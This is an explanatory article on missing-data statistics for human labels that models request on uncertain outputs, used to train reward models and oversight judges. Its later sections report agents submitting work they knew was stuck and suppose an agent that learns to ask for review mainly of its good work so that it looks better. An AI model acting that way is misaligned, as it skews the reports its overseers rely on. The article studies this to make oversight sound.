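# Human Labels Requested on Uncertain Model Outputs: When to Correct for Missing Data in Reward-Model and Oversight Training

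## Model-requested labels and the theory of missing data

Developers of language models rely on people to judge the models' outputs, for example by comparing two answers to the same question or deciding whether a single answer breaks a rule. They use these judgements, or labels, to train further models and to measure how often outputs go wrong. People can read only a small share of the outputs, and many systems choose that share by scoring how unsure a model is about each output and sending the uncertain ones to a person. The labelled outputs are then not a random sample of all outputs. Statisticians have studied this kind of problem, known as missing data, since the 1970s. An unlabelled output is a case with a missing value, and as in other missing-data problems, the analyst has to determine when the selection can be ignored and when it calls for a correction.

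### Preference labels and reward models

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person likes better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. When someone asked who the South African president is, an older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. The label is relative, so one response can be preferred even when both are wrong.

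A reward model is a model that learns from human judgements to score outputs, usually from comparisons like this one. Developers typically take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a small layer that produces one number. What gives the number its meaning is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, derives the version now in use. Each item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and a person prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the score, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

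$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores.

Training consists of adjusting the model to lower a loss, averaged over the labelled pairs. For a pair whose preferred response has score $r_{\text{chosen}}$ and whose other response has score $r_{\text{rejected}}$, the loss is

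$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. Liu and colleagues point out that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, this is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences. That is a large part of why statistical theory about regressions with missing outcomes applies here.

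The average covers only labelled pairs. But developers then train a language model to produce responses that the finished reward model scores highly, so the reward model ends up scoring kinds of responses that no person ever compared.

### Oversight labels, and why people see mostly the uncertain outputs

An oversight label is a judgement on a single output, such as "this output breaks the rule" or "this sentence is false". Developers use such labels to train or check a judge, meaning a model that grades or flags another model's outputs in place of a person. For example, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, describe a content moderation system in which a language model decides whether a post violates a policy, and a second, much simpler model estimates the probability that the decision is correct. If that probability falls below a threshold, the post goes to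 a human reviewer. They chose the threshold using a ratio of about 0.64 between the cost of a review and the cost of a missed error.

The obvious reason for such rules is to save money. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 for preference data as a small one. The practice is nearly as old as modern reward modelling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained several reward models to predict which of two short video clips a person would prefer, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, but the paper's own tests showed that this way of choosing pairs made performance worse on some tasks. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used uncertainty estimates to choose which responses to annotate,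 and matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as a sixth of the annotated data. A standard baseline in *CoAct* (2026) selects the pairs whose order is least certain under the Bradley-Terry model. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes review of low-confidence items as the dominant way of dividing text annotation between people and language models, and cites reported savings of 50–96%.

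A second reason is that people can still be more accurate than an AI rater on the cases where it is unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI rater check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They ran the rater 50 times on each sentence, discarded malformed runs, and measured its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority verdict. Overall, the AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human verdicts on those 280 sentences and AI verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

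Ignoring the confident outputs is still unsafe. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested whether labels with a model confidence of 0.9 or more reached a modest 85% accuracy on the median task, and concluded that they were not accurate enough to keep unconditionally.

### Notation and a pool of 1,000 outputs

Four letters are enough to describe these systems.

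- $X$ is everything on record about an output: the prompt, the text, the user's language, the date. For a comparison it includes both responses.
- $U$ is the model's uncertainty about the output, however the system computes it.
- $Y$ is the human label, with $Y=1$ for a violation or, in a comparison, for a preference for the first response. It has a value for every output, including those nobody looks at: the label a person would have given.
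- $R$ equals 1 if the system requested a label and a person supplied it, and 0 otherwise.

The request rule is the procedure that decides which outputs go to a person. The request probability, $\pi(X,U)$, which statisticians call the propensity, is the chance that the rule sends a given output for labelling. If people answer every request, it is also the probability that $R=1$. Positivity is the condition that $\pi(X,U)$ is above zero for every output in the population of interest. A hard threshold violates positivity; under the 0.62 cut-off of Jain and colleagues, for example, 1,638 of the 1,918 sentences had no chance of reaching a human rater.

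Suppose a judge is confident about 800 of 1,000 outputs and unsure about the other 200. Violations occur in 5% of the confident group and 40% of the unsure group. Under the request rule, each output has a 0.05 probability of being sent for labeling if it is in the confident group and 0.8 if it is in the unsure group, and people label every output they are sent. The label counts below are averages over many runs of the rule.

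| Group | Outputs | Violations | Request probability | Labels | Violations among labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 800 | 40 | 0.05 | 40 | 2 |
| Unsure | 200 | 80 | 0.8 | 160 | 64 |
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 120 | – | 200 | 66 |

The true violation rate is 120 in 1,000, or 12%, but the rate among the labels is 66 in 200, or 33%. The rates differ because the rule took four-fifths of its labels from the fifth of the pool where violations are most common, not because of labelling mistakes or a small sample. A third of all the violations are in the confident group, where people find only 2 of the 40.

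Real data can show much the same pattern. Jain and colleagues had reference answers for all 1,918 sentences, so they knew that their AI rater was wrong 12.3% of the time. With answers for only the 280 low-confidence sentences, they would have estimated its error rate at 39.5%.

### What Rubin set out to answer

Rubin (1973), in *Missing at Random*, observed that most articles on missing values assumed the values were "missing at random" and ignored why they were missing, and asked what would justify that. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, looked for the weakest general conditions under which an analyst who ignores the cause always reaches a correct inference. These conditions depend on the type of inference. Likelihood methods, which include minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, use the probability of the observed data under each candidate setting of the parameters. They require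 the data to be missing at random in a precise sense, and the parameters behind the missingness to be distinct from the ones the analyst wants to learn. Inference about how an estimate would vary over repeated samples also requires the observed data to be "observed at random". A selection process is ignorable if an analyst can leave it out without making the inference wrong. The conditions guarantee this in general, but they are not necessary in every problem. Little (2021), in *Missing Data Assumptions*, includes an example where the process is ignorable although the data are not missing at random.

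### Three kinds of missingness

Labels are **missing completely at random (MCAR)** if whether a label is missing has nothing to do with the item or its label:

$$P(R=1 \mid X,U,Y) = P(R=1).$$

A developer who picks 200 of the 1,000 outputs at random gets labels of this kind. On average, 24 of the 200 are violations, and this raw rate of 12% matches the true rate.

Labels are **missing at random (MAR)** if, given what is on record, whether a label is missing does not depend on the missing label:

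$$P(R=1 \mid X,U,Y) = P(R=1 \mid X,U).$$

The request rule in the example pool heavily favours violations, but only because the judge is more often unsure about them. Among the unsure outputs, a violation and a harmless output have the same 0.8 chance of being sent to a person. The labels are therefore "missing at random" (MAR), although "at random" here has little to do with its everyday meaning. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains that under MAR the chance of being missing is the same within groups defined by the observed data.

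Labels are **missing not at random (MNAR)** if whether a label is missing depends on its value, even after accounting for everything on record. Suppose reviewers in the example find some violations too unpleasant to read through, and skip half of the violations among the 160 unsure outputs they receive. They return 128 labels, 32 of them violations. The violation rate in that group now appears to be 25% when it is 40%, and nothing in $X$ or $U$ distinguishes the skipped items from the rest. A milder real case is in the method of Christiano and colleagues, who let people mark two clips as impossible to compare and then left the pair out of the database, so whether a judgement was included depended on the judgement itself.

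Older papers can mislead because the vocabulary took time to settle. Seaman, Galati and colleagues write in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) that Rubin's 1976 paper does not mention MCAR and defines MAR only for the pattern of missing data that actually occurred. Most later authors use a stronger definition, which requires the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The difference rarely matters for a request rule written in code, because the rule sets the probability of requesting a label for each output regardless of what that label turns out to be.

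Several recent papers apply this framework to human labels on AI outputs. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) consider a moderator who can either say which of two models' risk ratings for a post looks more accurate or establish the truth through a costly investigation. They let the probability of each request depend on the post and the two ratings but not on the unseen answer, which is the MAR condition. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption for comparisons between language models, with an indicator for whether a person compared a given pair.

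MAR does not require $U$ to measure uncertainty well. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026), a language model predicted the rolls of biased dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence averaged 90.9 out of 100 where the description held no information and 14.8 where it was most informative. Choosing outputs to label based on that number would waste labels, but the labels would still be missing at random as long as the developer recorded the number and nothing else affected the choice.

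MAR usually fails on the second proviso. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the general problem, in which the person or system assigning cases uses "soft information", such as an interview or an unlogged history, that bears on the outcome but never enters the data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) shows that the damage can be severe. In one simulation, houses above a price cut-off were 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have their price recorded, and none of the six estimators tested remained valid. Five of the six combine a few true labels with many model predictions.

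### Training a model and measuring a rate

Whether MAR labels need a correction depends on how the developer uses them. Measuring a violation rate means estimating $P(Y=1)$, an average over the whole pool, while training a judge or a reward model means learning $P(Y=1 \mid X,U)$, the probability of a label given an output's characteristics.

In the example pool, 2 of the 40 labels from the confident group are violations (5%), as are 64 of the 160 from the unsure group (40%). Both match the true rates because, within each group, selection did not depend on the label. A model that can tell the groups apart therefore learns the right answer from the raw labels, provided Rubin's conditions hold. But the overall rate in the raw labels is 33%, almost three times the true 12%. A safety report using these labels would need a correction, such as weighting each label by one divided by its request probability,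 which restores the 12%.

The distinction weakens when the model is too simple for its task. If a judge gives every output the same probability of being a violation, the value that best fits the 200 labels is 33%, so training reproduces the whole error of the raw rate. That judge is an extreme case of a misspecified model, one that cannot represent the true relation between outputs and labels under any setting of its parameters. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) describes a related problem when a language model supplies the preference labels in place of people. The model's disagreements with people may cancel out over the ordinary mix of comparisons, but choosing comparisons actively changes the mix, so they no longer cancel.

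Even a model that can represent both groups has little data for one of them. It must learn that group's 5% violation rate from about 40 labels, which contain 2 violations on average and none in roughly 13% of runs.

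## When a model's uncertainty decides which outputs are labelled

The labels in the example pool are missing at random because of how the request rule works, and anyone can confirm this by reading its code. For each output, the system looks up the request probability $\pi(X,U)$, draws a number $V$ at random between 0 and 1, and sends the output to a person if $V$ is below $\pi(X,U)$. The draw has nothing to do with the label. As long as people answer every request,

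$$P(R=1 \mid X,U,Y) = P(V<\pi(X,U) \mid X,U,Y) = \pi(X,U).$$

Given the observed data, the probability of requesting a label does not depend on the label $Y$, so the labels are missing at random (MAR). In most applications of Rubin's theory, the analyst has to argue that MAR is plausible, for instance by guessing why some people refuse to state their income. Here MAR holds by design because the developer writes the request rule.

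The rule may also use labels that people have already given. Dong and colleagues use a small labelled set to work out the probabilities that each remaining item gets a full investigation, a quick comparison or no human judgement, and then draw at random. According to Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth's *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (2021), the chance that an item comes next may depend on the whole pool and on the items already chosen, but not on the labels of items that nobody has chosen yet. The usual rules for picking comparisons meet this condition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists rules based on the variance among several reward models, on expected improvement, and on how many candidate reward functions an answer would rule out, all of which a system can compute before a person answers.

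### Thresholds, batches and retraining

The simplest rule compares a score with a fixed threshold. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, trained a language model on about 62,000 response pairs and requested a preference label only when the model was unsure, meaning that its scores for the two responses differed by less than 1.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 1.5 gives the higher-scored response an 82% chance of being preferred. The inequality in the paper's printed formula points the other way, but requests rose from 16,000 at a threshold of 1.0 to 43,000 at 1.8, which fits only this reading. The model trained with about 32,000 labels averaged 59.01 on six benchmarks, compared with 58.66 for a model trained with all 62,000.

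For the remaining pairs, Ji and colleagues trained on the model's own guess as if it were a label. The guess only predicts $Y$, so these pairs still have $R=0$. If a dataset stores guesses and human labels in the same column without marking which is which, $R$ is lost, and any correction needs $R$.

Other systems rank a batch by uncertainty and request labels for the top $k$ outputs, so whether an output gets a label depends on what else is in the batch. If reviewers can read ten outputs an hour, an output with an uncertainty of 0.7 will reach them when six others score higher that hour, but not when thirty do. The labels are still MAR, because the ranking uses only scores, but the analyst has to know which outputs shared a batch. If the busy hours are also the hours of a spam attack, an analyst who has only the individual scores will find that outputs with the same score were less likely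 to get a label when violations were common.

Top-$k$ lists, like thresholds, violate positivity, but that is a separate problem from MAR.

Many systems also work in rounds. They request some labels, retrain the model on them, score the remaining outputs again and request more, so earlier labels influence which later ones are missing. For example, a moderation system might receive posts in pairs, A and B, with both posts in a pair written by the same user. Half of all posts are violations, and the two posts in a pair have the same true label 90% of the time. The developer gets labels for every A and retrains the judge, which becomes unsure about B if A was a violation. The system then requests a label for B with probability 0.8 if A was a violation and 0.2 if A was harmless.

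As a result, 74% of the violating B posts get a label, but only 26% of the harmless ones do. The labels are clearly not MCAR, and the raw violation rate among labelled B posts is 74% when the true rate is 50%. They are still MAR, because requests are related to B's label only through A's label, which is on record. For example, among the pairs in which A was a violation, B had a 0.8 chance of being labelled whether or not it was a violation. Seaman and colleagues point out that a definition of MAR written for one item at a time cannot apply when one item's missingness depends on another item's label, although the dataset as a whole can still be MAR.

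The earlier labels affected the request only by changing the score that the retrained judge gave to B, so the analyst can use that score in the calculations instead of the labels, provided it is the score from the time of the request.

### Missing and recomputed scores

Suppose the developer of the example pool kept the labels but threw away the scores. People labelled 66 of the 120 violations (55%) and 134 of the 880 harmless outputs (15%). Without the scores to separate the confident group from the unsure group, selection depends heavily on the label, so the data are MNAR.

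The text of the outputs may still make the analysis possible. If a frozen model computed the scores from the text alone, the developer can recover them by rerunning the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). A rerun will not exactly reproduce scores that involve sampling, such as the agreement among 50 runs that Jain and colleagues used. But the difference is random noise unrelated to the label, so MAR still holds given the text. The developer has lost only the exact request probability.

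Recomputing the scores with a later checkpoint can do more harm, because the analysis then looks corrected when it is not. Suppose the developer trains the judge on the 200 labels until it is confident about all 200 outputs, while its scores for the other 800 stay the same. The recomputed scores then give every labelled output a request probability of 0.05. Each of the 160 labels from the unsure group now counts as 20 outputs, when it should count as 1/0.8 = 1.25. The 66 labelled violations therefore count as 1,320, which is impossible in a pool of 1,000 outputs. Many developers divide by the sum of the weights, however, and they would get 33%, which is the raw rate but looks plausible.

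The later score fails because it is partly a result of the selection. The judge is confident about the selected outputs because it trained on the labels people gave them. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish between the bias caused by choosing training data unevenly and the "overfitting bias" of evaluating a model on its own training data. The weights they derive for the first bias use each item's selection probability when it was chosen. Ji and colleagues' method updates the model after every batch, so the finished model's scores would be wrong for nearly all the requests. Training on its own guesses also makes the model more confident about pairs for which it requested no label.

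A usable log therefore has an entry for every output the rule was applied to, including those it did not select. Each entry should record the score, the checkpoint that produced it, the batch, the request probability and whether a label came back.

### Context that the reward model never sees

A score can also reflect information missing from the reward model's input. A deployed assistant may have a long conversation and a user profile, while the reward model gets only the last prompt and two responses.

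Suppose the same prompt and the same two responses come up 1,000 times. Half of the users are beginners, who prefer response A 80% of the time, and half are experts, who prefer it 40% of the time. Overall, users prefer A in 60% of cases. The system that requests labels has data on which group each user belongs to. Its predictions are much less certain for experts, so it requests a label in 10% of the beginners' cases and 90% of the experts'.

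| Context | Cases | Would prefer A | Request probability | Labels | Labels for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 500 | 400 | 0.1 | 50 | 40 |
| Experts | 500 | 200 | 0.9 | 450 | 180 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | – | 500 | 220 |

A reward model given only the text learns that people prefer A in 220 of 500 cases, or 44%. It scores A 0.24 points below B, when it should score A 0.41 points above. A language model trained to maximize this reward model's scores would therefore learn to write like B. More labels from the same rule would only make the 44% estimate more precise. A larger reward model would not help either, because the relevant information is not in its input.

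Let $X$ be the text alone and let $U$ be the score, which here depends on who the user is. Given $X$ and $U$, the labels are MAR, since an expert who prefers A is as likely to receive a request as an expert who prefers B. The labels are not MAR given $X$ alone, because 37% of the 600 cases where people would prefer A have a label, compared with 70% of the 400 cases where they would prefer B.

The logged request probabilities are enough to correct the average. Weighting each label by one over its request probability gives $40/0.1 + 180/0.9 = 600$ cases for A, out of $50/0.1 + 450/0.9 = 1{,}000$. This recovers the 60% without the analyst having to identify the experts. However, experts still prefer B 60% of the time, so a reward model that has no information about the user will be wrong for them more often than not.

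### Models that request their own review

In all these cases, separate code used a score to decide when to request a label. Agents (language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) often decide for themselves when to stop and consult a person. That decision may depend on something that is related to whether the output is correct but isn't recorded. If so, the labels are MNAR for whoever oversees the agent.

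A developer can prevent this by making the agent record its reason for asking as a number and use that number to decide whether to ask. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the agent to rate, from 0 to 1, how much the user's request leaves unspecified, and to ask for clarification whenever the rating reaches a threshold. If the agent always obeys, the recorded rating fully determines whether it asks, and MAR holds even if the ratings are poor. The developer can check obedience by testing whether the agent asked exactly when its rating reached the threshold.

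Without such a rule, there is reason to expect the agent's choice to correlate with its errors. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, state its confidence, and then judge whether each answer was right. It answered 75.5% correctly. It judged 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones to be right.

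This self-check involved no request to a person. If a system sent people exactly the answers that the model rejected, they would receive about 93 of every 1,000 answers, and 78 of those would be wrong. So 84% of the labelled answers would be wrong, compared with 24.5% of all answers, and 167 wrong answers would go unreviewed.

Recording more about each answer would reduce the problem. Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict the model's verdicts from two signals an overseer could log, the probability the model gave to the words of its answer and its stated confidence. They measured success by AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen accepted answer gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen rejected one. The two signals together gave an AUROC of 0.832. Adding whether the answer was actually correct raised this to 0.865, so the verdict still depended on the true label after accounting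 for both signals, which is the MNAR pattern, at least for an overseer who logs only those two signals. The comparison left out the text of the question, which an overseer also has and which helps predict errors. Among wrong answers, a simple classifier using the model's internal activations predicted which errors the model would catch with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the outward signals.

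Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, give some evidence that a thorough record could capture most of this. They first predicted errors from signals visible outside the model: the prompt, the answer's text and format, word probabilities, and agreement across repeated samples. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding the model's internal activations raised AUROC by only 0.004 on a task of recalling cybersecurity identifiers and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the outside signals were already close to perfect on that task. Both models they tested are also small, and neither was working as an agent.

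While working, an agent may learn things that its final output doesn't show. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person. On the database tasks, the share of gaps that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about was 61% when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. An overseer who wants to account for an agent's requests therefore needs the full log of what the agent looked at.

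### How well requests track errors

Evidence from 2026 suggests that where agents ask for help is only a partial guide to where they need it. Across the four models that Trinh and colleagues tested, agents asked about between 14% and 61% of the gaps, and between 26% and 57% of their questions concerned a real gap. In 45% of what the paper classifies as Opus 4.6's alignment failures, the model recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. If the overseer stores that reasoning, it becomes part of $X$ and can help to explain which outputs went unreviewed. Otherwise, the labels omit errors that the agent had already noticed.

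Newer models do not clearly do better. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), nine models carried out 74 computer tasks for simulated users, who often left out requirements. Only 24% of the models' 609 questions were about something the user had omitted. GPT-6 Astra performed worse when users phrased the tasks in their own words, and requiring it to ask a clarification question was not enough to recover the lost performance.

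Replacing a model also replaces the rule that decides when to request a label. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and let them act on it or pass the case to a person. The researchers estimated that GPT-5-mini would pass half of its cases to a person at an accuracy of about 53%, and GPT-5-nano, from the same family, at about 91%. When the models were not told the accuracy, they overestimated their own in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), where models followed instructions for placing pieces, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7% of turns with images, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-4.1 in 3.5%. All three asked more often when their beliefs about which piece the person meant were more spread out, but the relationship was weak. Labels pooled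 from several model versions come from several request rules, so the log should record which version made each request.

Training can also change the rule. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for questions that addressed a real gap and penalised it for irrelevant ones, and its questions became more complete and more precise. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a smaller model to write out the stated accuracy, calculate the expected cost of acting and then decide. It made the right choice almost every time, including on a type of task absent from its training. Writing out the calculation helps with missing data because the decision then follows from recorded numbers. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the model made one up, and its decisions were right about 84% of the time.

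How often deployed agents stop to ask is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic took this as a sign of some calibration, but warned that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Claude classified 35% of the stops as offering a choice between approaches, 13% as clarifying a vague request, and 12% as asking for missing passwords or access. Someone who treats every stop as a request for review will mix preference labels with exchanges that contain no judgement of the output.

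Labels that an agent requests on its own work can make it look worse or better than it is. They make it look worse if it asks mainly when it detects an error, but an agent that has learned that bad reviews count against it might ask mainly about its good work, which would make it look better. The labels alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

### Rewards that an agent sees only on request

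Reinforcement-learning theorists study a formal version of this situation. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent moves between states by taking actions and sees a reward after each one. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) analyses a variant in which a monitor either shows the agent the reward or shows nothing. A hidden reward still counts towards the agent's goal, just as a task remains the same when a human supervisor goes home. One monitor in *Beyond Optimism* (2024) shows the reward only if the agent asks, and each request carries a penalty of 0.2.

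The conditions for learning here resemble those for using requested labels. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) lists two relevant ones. The agent must have some chance of seeing the reward for every state and action (positivity), and the monitor must be truthful, meaning that it shows either the true reward or nothing. When some rewards can never be seen, the algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues assumes they have the worst possible value. They prove that it learns a nearly optimal policy under that assumption, though it avoids some actions that would have been good.

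Even when a monitor is truthful, the missing rewards may not be missing at random (MAR), because under the formal definition the monitor's decision to show a reward can depend on the reward itself. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the monitor shows every 1 but only half of the 0s. The rewards shown average 0.67, while the true average is 0.5, so the agent overestimates the action's value even though every reward it sees is accurate.

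In one example from *Beyond Optimism*, the best policy is to walk to the goal without turning on the monitor that shows the reward, because the agent collects the reward either way. Similarly, an agent penalized for each label request will tend to stop asking once it has learned its task and is confident. Most of its labels will then come from early in training, so few will show how well it copes if its users or tasks change later.

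### When the request changes the label

Requesting a label can also change the label a reviewer gives. For example, reviewers might become stricter when they see a notice reading "the model was unsure about this output". If $Y(0)$ is the label a reviewer would give without the notice and $Y(1)$ is the label they would give with it, the developer wants $Y(0)$ but collects $Y(1)$.

Suppose the notice appears on outputs from the unsure group in the example pool and leads reviewers to mark one in ten of the harmless ones as violations. The group then appears to contain 92 violations instead of 80. Weighting by the request probabilities gives an overall violation rate of 13.2%, when the true rate is 12%. A missing-data correction cannot remove this error, because missing labels did not cause it. If people reviewed all 1,000 outputs and saw the same notices, the result would still be 13.2%. In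 the terminology of monitored decision processes, the monitor is no longer truthful.

The developer can avoid the problem by showing reviewers the same screen for every output and mixing requested items with randomly chosen ones. If the notice has to stay, the developer can measure how much it changes reviewers' labels by hiding it on a random half of the items. Both steps are harder when an agent asks for its own review, because the question reveals that the agent was unsure. An agent that offers a choice between two approaches also limits the person's comparison to those two. The developer can still give the same output to a second reviewer without the agent's question and compare the two answers.

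## When annotators and users decide what to label

A person who receives a request may skip the output, put it off or never reply. The chance that an output ends up with a label is therefore a product of two probabilities:

$$P(R=1 \mid X,U,Y) = \pi(X,U)\times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{request},X,U,Y).$$

The developer sets the first factor. The second depends on people and may vary with the label $Y$. If it does, the labels are missing not at random (MNAR), however well the developer designed the requests. When users click a feedback button without being asked, the second factor alone determines which outputs get labeled.

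### How label-dependent selection shifts the odds

Take outputs that look the same in everything on record, and write $X$ for that whole record, including the score. Let $a$ be the share that people answer when the label would be 1, and $b$ the share they answer when it would be 0. By Bayes' theorem, the labels equal to 1 are proportional to $P(Y=1 \mid X)\,a$ and the labels equal to 0 to $P(Y=0 \mid X)\,b$. Dividing one by the other gives

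$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid X,R=1)}{P(Y=0\mid X,R=1)} = \frac{P(Y=1\mid X)}{P(Y=0\mid X)}\times\frac{a}{b}.$$

The observed odds equal the true odds times the ratio of the two labels' response rates. The request probability cancels because it is the same for both labels. Low response rates don't distort the odds as long as the two rates are equal.

Suppose annotators receive 1,000 comparisons and would prefer A in half of them. They answer 90% of the time when they prefer A and 50% of the time when they prefer B.

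| Would prefer | Comparisons | Response rate | Answers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 90% | 450 | 64% |
| B | 500 | 50% | 250 | 36% |
| All | 1,000 | – | 700 | 100% |

The true odds are 1 and the observed odds are 450/250 = 1.8, which is 0.9/0.5.

The effect on a reward model depends on what distinguishes A from B. If A is always the longer answer, the model will learn to score longer answers higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of preferring one answer to another are the difference between their scores, so the skipping raises the coefficient for being the longer answer from its correct value of zero to log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. A language model trained on these scores would learn to write longer answers, although people had no overall preference for them.

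If A is the response on the left of the screen, and the interface puts each response there half the time, the error cancels. When a share $p$ of people prefer a given response, the number of labels favouring it is proportional to $0.9p + 0.5p = 1.4p$, and the number against it is proportional to $1.4(1-p)$. Randomising the order therefore prevents skipping that depends only on position from biasing a reward model.

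The formula also covers labels on single outputs. The reviewers in the first section who skipped half the violations had a ratio of 0.5, which halved the odds of a violation in the unsure group. If the ratio is 0.5 for every output, all of a judge's log-odds fall by 0.69, so the judge still ranks outputs correctly but its probabilities are too low. If reviewers skip half of the gory violations but none of the spam, the ranking is wrong too.

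An analyst can't work out the ratio from the 700 answers alone. The answers would look the same if people preferred A in 643 comparisons and answered 70% of the comparisons whichever option they preferred. The analyst needs either a record that explains why people skipped items or new labels for those items.

### Skipped items and work queues

Annotators often skip comparisons for reasons a log can record, such as long responses, an unfamiliar language, a subject they don't know or the end of a shift. If these reasons account for the skipping, the labels are MAR given the log. In the example, suppose programmers received 500 comparisons, always preferred A and answered 90% of them, while the other annotators always preferred B and answered 50% of theirs. The annotator's profession would explain the whole gap in response rates, and an analyst who had it on record could correct for it.

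MAR fails when people skip because of the same reaction that would have produced the label, as the reviewers in the first section did. An annotator might also avoid a choice that would be awkward to justify to a supervisor. Asking people why they skipped helps tell these cases apart, but the stated reason can't be used as an ordinary control variable because it exists only for skipped items.

Some annotation tools show a list and let people pick which items to label. Someone who has not opened an item can choose it only from what the list shows, so the missing labels are plausibly missing at random (MAR) if the log stores the preview, any model score, the order of the items and who was looking at the list. MAR stops being plausible if people can open an item, read it and leave it unlabeled. To detect this, the log should store every opening as well as every finished label. Serving items one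 at a time in random order removes the choice. Robinson, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests*, give the example of requests left over at the end of an annotator's day. If the order was random, the labels for those requests are missing completely at random (MCAR).

### Near-ties and "cannot tell"

When two responses seem about equally good, many annotators skip the pair or answer "cannot tell", and developers often drop it, as Christiano and colleagues did. Dropping these pairs makes the reward model overestimate the differences between responses, even though the annotator favoured neither side.

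Suppose the better of two responses has a true reward 1 point higher. A person perceives this gap as $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and prefers whichever response feels better. If $\varepsilon$ has a logistic distribution, so that $P(\varepsilon<t)=\sigma(t)$, this gives the Bradley-Terry model, and the person prefers the better response with probability $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%.

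Now suppose they skip whenever the felt gap is between −1 and 1. They choose the better response when the felt gap exceeds 1, which requires $\varepsilon>0$ and happens 50% of the time. They choose the worse one when it is below −1, which requires $\varepsilon<-2$ and happens 12% of the time. They skip the remaining 38%. Among the answers, 0.50/(0.50 + 0.12), or 81%, favour the better response, and the reward model learns a gap of 1.43.

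The odds formula gives the same result. People who lean towards the better response answer 68% of the time, because their feeling tends to be stronger, and those who lean the other way answer 44%. The ratio of 1.54 turns true odds of 2.72 into observed odds of 4.19. For a true gap $d$ and a skipping threshold $\tau$, the learned gap is

$$\log\frac{1+e^{\tau+d}}{1+e^{\tau-d}}.$$

With a threshold of 1, this widens small gaps by about 46% and adds almost 1 point to very large ones, without changing the order of the responses. But when developers train a language model on the scores, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and scaling up the rewards by 46% has the same effect as cutting that penalty by about a third. If annotators say "cannot tell" more readily about medicine than about cooking, the medical gaps also grow relative to the cooking gaps.

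Forcing a choice can cause the opposite error. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) use a 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model that includes ties. With a suitable setting, it gives exactly the 50%, 12% and 38% above. They assume that people pick at random when they must choose between tied responses, and prove that the learned gaps then shrink.

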